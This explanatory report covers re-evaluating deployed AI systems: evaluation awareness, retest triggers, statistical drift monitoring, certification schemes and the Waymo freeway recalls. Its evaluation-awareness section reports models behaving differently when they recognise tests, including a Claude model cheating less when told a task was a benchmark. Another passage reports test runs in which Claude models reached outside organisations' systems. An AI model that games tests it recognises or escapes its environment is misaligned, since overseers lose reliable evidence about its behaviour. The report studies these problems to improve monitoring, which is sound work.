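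Organisations don't always know that their use of AI has changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. Participants said it was hard to keep up when vendors add features to AI products already in use, and to know which systems employees use on their own devices.

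People also change as they get used to a system. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers rejected fewer dangerous commands the longer a session lasted. The same could happen at the eye clinic if human readers see the system's provisional grade next to each referral and gradually stop questioning it. A drill in the first week would not reveal this change. If the fallback failed on 10% of referrals instead of 1% as a result, the estimated harms would rise from 44 to 76.

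### When knowledge changes

A weakness found after a system passes a test was already there when it passed. Test scores can also be wrong from the day they are published. OpenAI published Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, on 3 September 2026 and revised them on 22 September because the test had been set up wrongly.

Other errors take longer to find. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

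These discoveries can change a company's overall assessment. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had rated another model, Fable 5, as a very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

New knowledge about a risk calls for a different response than a change in the inputs, even when both lead to the same estimate. Suppose the clinic follows up its patients and learns that 30% of failures lead to harm, not 20%. The estimate becomes 218 × 0.3, or about 65 per 100,000, the same as when the unfamiliar share rose to 3%. When the share rose, earlier patients had faced the lower risk. With the corrected harm rate, the system has been harming about 65 patients a year since it started, and the clinic may need to call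 some earlier patients back.

### Where evidence lasts

Safety evidence can remain valid for years if the equipment, software, users and inputs all stay the same, because age alone does not invalidate a test result. A likely example is the evidence for a camera that inspects one design of bottle cap under a fixed lamp, using software that nobody updates. That evidence may go out of date if the supplier changes the colour of the plastic.

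Some medical systems also degrade slowly. The AUROC of Kopanitsa's system C fell by only 0.02, within the margin of error, although its calibration worsened. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* found only a modest decline when a model that predicts deaths after surgery went into live use.

How long evidence lasts also depends on what it is used to support. In the Perth simulation, a model retrained every three years ranked patients as well as one retrained every week, with an AUROC of 0.843 for both, but its average bed error was 5.9, compared with 2.6 for the weekly model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a similar pattern. Its model's AUROC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, while its bed error grew to 7.4 a day. A hospital that uses such a model to decide whom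 to see first can rely on old evidence for longer than one that uses it to plan beds.

### Tests that a model recognises

Some test results never applied to real use, because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, and evaluation awareness has since become common enough to undermine some safety tests.

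Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. At a high effort setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only three days for the tests.

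Anthropic's audits use a model's internal signals as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

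Counting what models write is a poor measure of what they recognise. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the UK institute's comparison of two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions unprompted that it is being tested | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

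The newer model's unprompted remarks suggest that it is less aware of tests, but it was far better at identifying them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six open models. A probe could tell test questions from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness.

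Probes can't yet fill this gap reliably. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a § sign to its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether three kinds of tool that read a model's internal numbers could predict when the sign would appear. None consistently did better than chance.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But Ivanov cites an Anthropic experiment in which misaligned behaviour rose moderately when one internal signal of being tested was suppressed in Opus 4.6.

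The effect can also appear from one model version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a finding that awareness of being tested makes no difference can go out of date with the next release.

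Recognising that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI points out that a model may recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly which behaviour the test rewards. A model may also act carelessly because it believes nothing in the test is real.

Repeating the same test does not correct for an agent that recognises tests. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.2% of them. A tester who runs 1,000 tests can expect two failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.63% on the failure rate. With 10,000 tests and 20 failures, the bound falls to 0.29%. The extra tests make the tester more confident in an estimate of about 0.2%, when the rate in tasks the agent takes to be real is 2%.

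More realistic tests are a better remedy. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks started from real conversations, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them. That is far less often than in Apollo's tests but well above the 0.76% in the original conversations, although those came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. Awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't express still could.

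## Deciding when to test again

The upper bound on the eye clinic's harm rate was 49.7 per 100,000 photographs, just under its tolerance of 50, so almost any change for the worse would push the bound over that limit. The clinic can't repeat 1,200 tests every week, so it needs written rules for when to test again and how much to repeat.

### A date, a change or a signal

A re-evaluation can start on a set date, after a change to the system, or when monitoring picks up a warning sign.

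| Starting point | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A date, such as the start of each quarter | Slow drift, and changes that nobody recorded | Anything that goes wrong between two dates |
| A change, such as a new model version | Faults in an update, before users meet them | Changes outside the system, and updates that a supplier doesn't announce |
| A signal, such as a rise in errors | The effects of a problem, whatever caused it | Harm that doesn't show up in the figures being monitored |

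If the clinic tests every quarter, a fault that starts at a random moment lasts six or seven weeks on average before the next test. Testing after each update finds faults sooner, but only when the clinic knows about the update that caused them.

Signals are only as good as the measurements behind them, and a confident wrong grade usually produces no signal. Srivastava therefore treats a lack of signals from an unmonitored route to harm as an unresolved question, never as evidence of safety.

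Most organisations will need all three. For the highest-priority risks, Srivastava suggests daily automated checks, a weekly review by a person, a monthly retest of the safeguards, and permission to operate that expires after 90 days. For the lowest-priority risks, the checks are monthly, the reviews and retests are yearly, and permission lasts 365 days. These figures are illustrative defaults and don't come from data.

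### Matching each trigger to the evidence it affects

The clinic's harm estimate combines four rates: the share of photographs beyond the limits (b), the detector's miss rate (m), the fallback's failure rate (f) and the share of failures that do harm (h). Most changes put only one or two of these in doubt.

| Trigger | Evidence in doubt | What the clinic repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains or compresses the model | m, and accuracy on familiar photographs | Detector and accuracy tests, including the choice of threshold |
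| One site buys a new camera | b and m for that site | The same tests, using that camera's photographs |
| Two readers leave | f | The load drill |
| An audit finds more unfamiliar photographs | b, and f if the readers are already busy | The calculation, and perhaps the load drill |
| Follow-up finds more harm per failure | h | The calculation, and a review of past patients |
| A patient reports a missed tumour | m for near cases | Detector tests on similar cases |
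| The health service changes its grading rules | Accuracy | Accuracy tests, after specialists regrade the test photographs |

Srivastava's *R-BED* proposal of November 2026 turns this idea into a register. Each piece of evidence has a review date and sometimes a hard expiry date, and lists the parts of the system it depends on. The effect of a change then depends on its size and on how important the changed part is to the evidence:

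| Size of the change | To a critical part | To a relevant part | To a peripheral part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Patch | Review | None | None |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the evidence can support the existing permission until a deadline but cannot support new decisions. In the clinic's register, the detector test would depend critically on the model and the load drill only peripherally, so a minor model update would require a new detector test but would not affect the drill. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, which gives teams a reason to list them.

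Nobody has tested the scheme, and Srivastava says it is an open question whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost. The scheme also relies on someone judging the size of a change beforehand, and the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering may well have looked minor. Small patches can also add up to a large change, which the scheme doesn't model, so Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit on accumulated changes.

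### Stating when a safety case expires

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the safety case from outside the company for about four person-months and described the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

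One of the reviewers' questions was how long the argument was supposed to hold. According to the model's documentation, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level of ability. The reviewers object that the safety case depends on the model lacking some abilities that DeepMind is actively trying to improve, such as situational awareness (a model's understanding of what it is and its circumstances).

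They recommend that developers state:

- the period for which the safety case should hold;
- the events that trigger a re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment;
- how the developer will detect that something has undermined the case;
- measurable boundaries, based on the model version, the setting and capability thresholds.

A hypothetical safety case might set this boundary: "This case covers version 2.5, used for coding by two named teams with no access to live services, until a model passes two of our stealth tests." These conditions are easy to check except for the last, which is weaker because, as Barrett and colleagues note, a model that becomes stealthy enough will defeat the tests for stealth. A developer shouldn't rely on stealth test scores alone to learn that its safety case has expired.

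The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. A missing expiry date would matter much less for a research paper.

Keeping a safety case current is expensive. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that this work is mostly manual and error-prone, and that engineers tend to overestimate how much a change affects. They propose a framework that links each claim to a monitor, which reopens the claim if an assumption fails or confidence drops too low. After a change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and redo the last two groups in order of cost and importance to safety. So far they have built only the part of the framework used during design, for a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store.

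Lee and colleagues offer a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The claim rests on a change-control procedure, safety indicators that stay within preset bounds, and a comparison showing no statistically significant decline from the previous version. A small test makes the comparison too easy to pass. Suppose the old version fails 2 of 200 cases and the new one fails 6. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still do at least that much worse by chance about one time in seven, so the decline isn't significant, even though the failure rate may have tripled. It is safer to require that the upper bound on the new version's failure rate stays within the tolerance.

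### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm one time in 20 when nothing has got worse. An organisation that runs the test every quarter for three years runs it 12 times. If each run uses fresh cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

The simplest remedy is an error budget, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests. To keep the total at 5%, each of the 12 tests gets 5% / 12, or 0.42%. If the tests have no planned end, the shares have to shrink so that they never add up to more than 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare two ways of doing this. One halves the share each time, and the other divides the first share by the square of the test's number:

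| Test | Equal shares of 12 | Halving | Dividing by squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.42% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2nd | 0.42% | 1.25% | 0.76% |
| 12th | 0.42% | 0.0012% | 0.021% |
| 13th | Nothing left | 0.0006% | 0.018% |

With halving, the later tests need overwhelming evidence to raise an alarm. Dividing by squares is less severe but still makes late problems hard to detect.

### A monthly schedule

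Suppose the clinic checks its fallback each month. Staff pick 200 referrals at random, including needless ones, and look up whether a reader graded each within two weeks. When the clinic approved the system, 1% were late. If 3% were late, the central estimate would rise from 44 to 51 harms per 100,000 photographs, which is above the tolerance.

Suppose the clinic raises an alarm if five or more of the 200 are late. If the true rate is still 1%, the chance of an alarm is 5.2%, which a spreadsheet can calculate with 1−BINOM.DIST(4,200,0.01,TRUE). If the rate has risen to 3%, replacing 0.01 with 0.03 gives a 72% chance of detecting the rise in any one month.

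Over a year, this rule has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the alarm at seven late referrals reduces that to 5%, but detection suffers:

| True rate | Alarm at five: one month | Alarm at five: within three months | Alarm at seven: one month | Alarm at seven: within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (false alarm) | 5% | 15% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 37% | 75% | 11% | 29% |
| 3% | 72% | 98% | 39% | 78% |

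A two-step rule works better than an alarm set at seven late referrals. If five or more referrals are late, staff check another 200 straight away and act only if five or more of those are late too. The false-alarm rate is about 0.3% a month (5.2% squared), and the chance of detecting a rise to 3% is 52% a month instead of 39%. Staff need the second sample in about one ordinary month in 20.

These calculations assume that referrals are late independently. But one backlog can delay dozens at once, so staff should first check whether the late referrals all come from the same week.

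### Bounds that hold however often one looks

Monthly tests with fresh cases waste some information, because each month's results are analyzed alone. Combining all the results would be better, but ordinary confidence bounds don't allow for repeated checking. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this by taking a bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time and recalculating it as simulated data grew to 1,000 results. The chance that it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%.

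A confidence sequence solves the problem. It is a series of bounds, updated as results arrive, with a stated chance, such as 95%, that every bound is right. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets against a claim, such as "at most 1% of referrals are late". She starts with £1. Each late referral multiplies her money by 3, and each punctual one multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, the bet is fair, because 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1. Ville's inequality limits her chance of ever reaching £20 to at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. If she reaches £20, the clinic can reject the claim with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

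Suppose five of 200 referrals are late in the first month. She then has 3^5 × (0.97 / 0.99)^195, or £4.54. If five are late again in the second month, she has £20.60 and the clinic raises an alarm. The alarm at seven would not have gone off in either month. Similar bets against every possible rate produce the confidence sequence, which at any moment contains the rates that no bet has ruled out.

The gambler is slow to detect a problem that starts long after she begins betting. After a year in which exactly 1% of referrals are late, she has about one four-billionth of a pound. If the rate then rose to 3%, she would typically need more than nine months to reach £20. Practical methods therefore keep starting new bets. Each new bet adds a chance of a false alarm, so these methods instead guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms.

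### Detecting a harmful rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to raise an alarm only when a system has got worse by more than a tolerated amount. With invented figures for the eye system, the steps are:

1. Choose what to measure, such as the share of wrong grades, and the rise that counts as harmful, here 3.5 percentage points.
2. Choose the total false-alarm rate, here 5%, and give half to each of the two bounds below.
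3. Calculate an upper bound on the original error rate from labelled photographs that the developers kept out of training. With 50 wrong grades in 1,000, it is 6.5%.
4. Add the tolerated rise, which puts the alarm line at 10%.
5. As labels arrive from real use, update a lower bound on the current error rate, using a confidence sequence.
6. Raise an alarm if the lower bound goes above 10%.

The method makes no assumption about how the inputs change, and harmless changes don't trigger its alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits by distorting the digits in several ways. Only moving the digits within the picture consistently triggered the alarm, although a person would arguably find that the mildest distortion. When they added fog to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently triggered it.

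When the error rate can drift, the method tracks its average since monitoring began, which can hide a recent rise. If 5% of the first 10,000 grades are wrong and the rate then jumps to 20%, the average doesn't reach 10% until another 5,000 photographs have arrived. The researchers fix this by starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in detecting a rise in risk shrinks as the rise grows.

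### Adapting to mild changes with WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, also use betting, but bet that new cases have become stranger or less strange than the old ones:

1. Give each labelled case a strangeness score, such as the gap between the prediction and the truth.
2. Find the share of cases, old and new together, that are stranger than the latest one. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
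3. Bet on the share. A gambler who expects strange cases multiplies her money by 1.5 minus the share, so a share of 0.03 gives her 1.47 times as much and a share of 0.9 leaves her with 0.6 times as much.
4. Run a second bet that considers only the inputs. If it grows large enough, the mix of inputs has probably changed.
5. Adjust for the new mix by reweighting the old cases. If cataract patients have gone from 10% of photographs to 20%, each old cataract photograph counts double and each of the others counts 0.89 times.
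6. Continue the main bet with these weights, and raise an alarm if it reaches its limit. A limit of £100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.
7. Use both bets to diagnose the cause. If both have grown large, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to help. If only the main bet has, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed without harming the predictions. The standard betting method still raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted to the change and did not.

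WATCH also detected harmful changes quickly. At the same false-alarm rate, it needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases on three datasets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the basic method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Much of this advantage disappeared when both methods used restarts. On bicycle-hire data, the delays with restarts were 156 cases for WATCH and 154 for the older method, although the older method took far longer to compute.

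The comparison also set the tolerated rise to zero, which removes the main advantage of Podkopaev and Ramdas's older method, that it lets users choose a tolerance. WATCH tests for changes that reweighting can't explain and has no setting for how much harm is acceptable. The clinic has a stated tolerance, so the older method seems better for deciding whether the system may stay in use. WATCH would be more useful for early warning and for finding the cause.

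The first four versions of the paper stated a theorem without a condition it needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added the condition and explain that their experiments satisfy it.

### Late labels and worn-out tests

Both methods require the right answers, or labels. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If the clinic learns of missed tumours only when patients return six months later, even a perfect statistical method will raise the alarm six months late. The clinic can avoid most of that delay by auditing random photographs every month. WATCH's second bet needs no labels, so the clinic can also run it immediately.

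A fixed test set becomes less reliable over time. Once its cases appear in published papers or in a supplier's logs, developers may train the next version on them, which will improve that version's score even if it is no safer. Developers can also tune to a test without training on it, by keeping whichever version scores best. Suppose they build ten versions that each fail 5% of the time and run all ten on the same 200 cases. Each version should fail ten cases on average, but the one they keep will typically fail only five or six. Its reported failure rate will be 2.5% or 3%, while its true rate is still 5%.

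The fallback is the easiest part of a retest to leave out, because testing the referral queue takes up readers' time, while a computer can grade stored photographs overnight. Srivastava recommends retesting important safeguards under overload, during partial outages, and when the monitor itself fails. Each week, the clinic could add a few photographs known to be bad to the ordinary queue without telling readers which cases are tests.

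### Fresh cases and comparable scores

Replacing the test cases prevents leakage but makes scores harder to compare. Suppose the old version failed 4% of last year's cases and the new version fails 6% of this year's. The system may be worse, or the new cases may be harder. The tester can find out by running both versions on both sets:

| | Last year's cases | Fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4% | 7% |
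| New version | 3% | 6% |

Here the fresh cases are harder, and the new version is slightly better on both sets. If it had failed 1% of last year's cases and 7% of the fresh ones, it would have improved only on the old cases, which would suggest leakage or tuning.

If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the tester can keep a secret set of test cases and replace the oldest quarter before each new test, so that no case is used in more than four tests. She should compare versions on the three-quarters of cases that consecutive tests share, and use the fresh ones to check for leakage. A set of 200 cases provides only 50 fresh ones per test, so small differences in the leakage check will often be due to chance.

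### How often to test

There is no agreed answer on when to test an AI system again. *AI 800-4*, a March 2026 report for NIST by Rao and colleagues, lists "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" as an open question, and NIST's announcement, *New Report*, also highlights it. One workshop participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. *AI 800-4* also repeats questions from earlier research about what should trigger a re-evaluation and when developers can stop re-evaluating a model.

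A single testing schedule is unlikely to suit every system, because the harm done by waiting to retest varies so much. An organisation can estimate that harm for its own system. If the eye clinic's detector began to miss 20% of unfamiliar photographs instead of 10%, the additional misses would cause about 3.3 extra harms a month. If late referrals rose from 1% to 3%, they would cause about 0.6 extra harms a month.

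If a test always catches the problem, a quarterly test finds it after a month and a half on average, and a monthly test after half a month. Moving from quarterly to monthly tests would prevent about 3.3 harms each time the detector got worse in this way, but only 0.6 each time the fallback did. The clinic has a stronger reason to test the detector monthly, though that means finding and labelling unfamiliar photographs. The monthly check on late referrals is still worth doing because it needs only the dates already in the clinic's records.

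## One-off certification and repeated evaluation compared

The eye clinic could avoid most of this retesting by buying a system that an outside body has tested once and certified, much as a laboratory certifies a bicycle helmet. Repeated evaluation costs more and never ends, so it is worth paying for only if it finds problems that a single test would miss.

### The case for a certificate

The requirements for a certificate are public before the test, and the maker can't loosen them after a bad result, as some AI companies have loosened their own limits. The certificate also names a version of the product, so if a patient sues over a missed tumour, a court can check whether the clinic was running that version with the approved settings. If the system changed every month, the court would first have to work out which version graded the photograph and which test results applied to it.

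Certification lets buyers compare products. If three vendors' systems grade the same 1,200 unseen photographs under the same rules, a clinic can see which one misses the fewest cases. Results are harder to compare when each vendor only monitors its own customers, because the clinics have different cameras and different numbers of cataract patients.

The cost is also known in advance. If collecting and labelling each photograph costs £20, 1,200 tests cost £24,000. Repeating them every quarter costs £96,000 a year, which could keep a small vendor out of the market.

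The best argument for using a certifier may be that it has no product to launch. But who assesses a system is a separate choice from how often to assess it, since a maker can assess its own product once and an outside auditor can return every year. Certifiers also aren't always neutral, because a maker that chooses and pays its certifier can look for a lenient one.

A one-off certificate goes out of date as the system changes. The maker could apply for a new one after each important change, but that can be slow. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked California to approve an updated passenger safety plan so that it could extend its service. The state approved it on 14 August, six and a half months later, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). That request was for an expansion, but if repairs took as long to approve,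 makers would have to leave a known fault in use while they waited. A regulator can exempt urgent repairs, but then the version in use is no longer the one that passed.

### The case for repetition

Some faults are too rare to show up before release. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy them commercially (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A fault that occurs once in a million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing in those 100,000 miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would run into it every two and a half days on average. A company would need to test for about 3 million miles to have a 95% chance of finding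 it before release.

Repetition also shows whether a repair worked. A certifier who has gone home can't find out that the maker fixed the wrong thing.

Researchers largely accept this argument, but the tools are immature. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put principles such as safety and accountability into practice in working AI systems. They argue that work done before deployment is not enough to establish trust in a learned system. But they found that many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic use. Monitoring tools rarely link a warning sign to a person who has to act on it.

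Critics object that continuous schemes let weak systems in early, because a regulator who expects to catch problems later may ask for less at the start. Withdrawing a service is also harder once people depend on it. Waymo's request to expand in California drew two protests and 29 responses in support, including some from disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

Keeping an entry test and widening the use in stages, as California does, addresses much of this. Whether that is enough depends on the worst that could happen in the early stages. The eye clinic can start with human readers checking every grade, so an early mistake does little harm. A developer can't do the same with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

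Repeated evaluation also tends to leave developers evaluating their own systems, since the operator owns the logs. This is a serious weakness, but regulators can reduce it. California's new rules require companies to report system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, along with the miles driven, so the state can calculate rates itself. Outsiders also witness some incidents, so the company's account is not always the only one. In November 2026 a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and the video spread widely.

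### How existing schemes mix the two

Most real schemes grant an initial approval and then require further checks. They differ in what they approve, what reopens the approval and who does the checks.

The UN's rules on automated driving rely heavily on checks after approval. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The maker presents a safety case arguing that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. It also needs an audited safety management system, the set of procedures it uses to find and control hazards. The maker must monitor the cars continuously once they are on the road and report the results, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

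Session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the drafts as relying more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes results somewhat harder to compare than certification results. National authorities could reasonably disagree about a safety case in a way that laboratories measuring a car's braking distance should not. Yet under the treaty behind the regulation, other member countries accept the approval that one of them grants. A companion text, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), sets similar requirements for countries outside that treaty, such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

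The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in some regulated products. Under Article 9, the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust. The provider must also monitor the system after sale. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, or any change to the intended purpose. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 move them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

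The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for future changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them and what could go wrong. For the eye system, the plan might allow yearly retraining, but only if the new detector misses no more than 120 of 1,200 fresh photographs. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. Detecting another disease would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. The plan therefore fixes the target as firmly as a certificate does and still lets the maker repair its product quickly, but its weak point is that the maker runs the tests.

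ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the company has procedures for assessing risk and follows them. They don't measure how often its products fail, so a clinic shouldn't treat the certificate as evidence that the eye system is safe.

Frontier AI companies approve their own models, using the thresholds in their safety frameworks. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy provides for a risk report every three to six months. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

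| Scheme | What it approves | What reopens approval | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | A type of vehicle, on the basis of a safety case and an audited management system | A change to the approved type | A national authority, using the maker's evidence and reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system for a stated purpose | A substantial modification, or the expiry of an outside body's certificate | Usually the provider, but an outside body for some products and biometric systems |
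| FDA change control plan | A device and a list of future changes | A significant change outside the plan | The FDA reviews the plan, and the maker tests each update |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures | Serious audit findings, or the end of the three years | An outside certification body |
| Frontier company frameworks | The release of a model | A more capable model, or a scheduled report | The company, with some outside review |

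In the UN, EU and FDA schemes, an approval is reopened mainly when the maker changes something, so drift in the eye clinic's photographs would not reopen it. Only monitoring after approval could reveal that drift, so the quality of the monitoring matters at least as much as the initial test.

### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo's freeway service is a good test of both approaches, because the company had permission in advance and watched its cars closely afterwards. In California, the company describes the operational design domain of its driverless cars, and the DMV issues a permit to use public roads if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

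Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reproduces the approved domain, which includes freeways, all speed limits, all hours and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. The list doesn't mention roadworks. Outside the permitted conditions, the car should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe state. The DMV had approved the same description by March 2025.

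Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025 (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). By then its cars had driven millions of miles in highway testing, according to Roads & Bridges' *Waymo Expands Self-Driving Robotaxi Service to Highways in Three U.S. Cities* (2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
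| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Its cars begin to return to the freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
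| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo has paused freeway rides across the US |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo describes the spring events in its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo says they happened because some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, while others gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff responded to closures. Seven cars then entered a construction zone within a month.

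For the June recall, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The company installed the update between 16 and 29 June. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* noted no reported injuries or deaths.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures. The DMV issued its order after two Bay Area events, in which three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates these to 5 and 6 November. The recall documents list three incidents on 9 November, which fits better with the timing in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.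 A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

The ban applied only to California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. Waymo had no final fix when it filed the November recall, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

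### What approval had missed

The approval covered freeways as a single kind of road, but a freeway with a closed lane is a different driving problem, even though most of the camera image looks like any other freeway. Waymo's cars had a fallback for conditions outside their domain, but it only works for a closure if the car recognises the closure.

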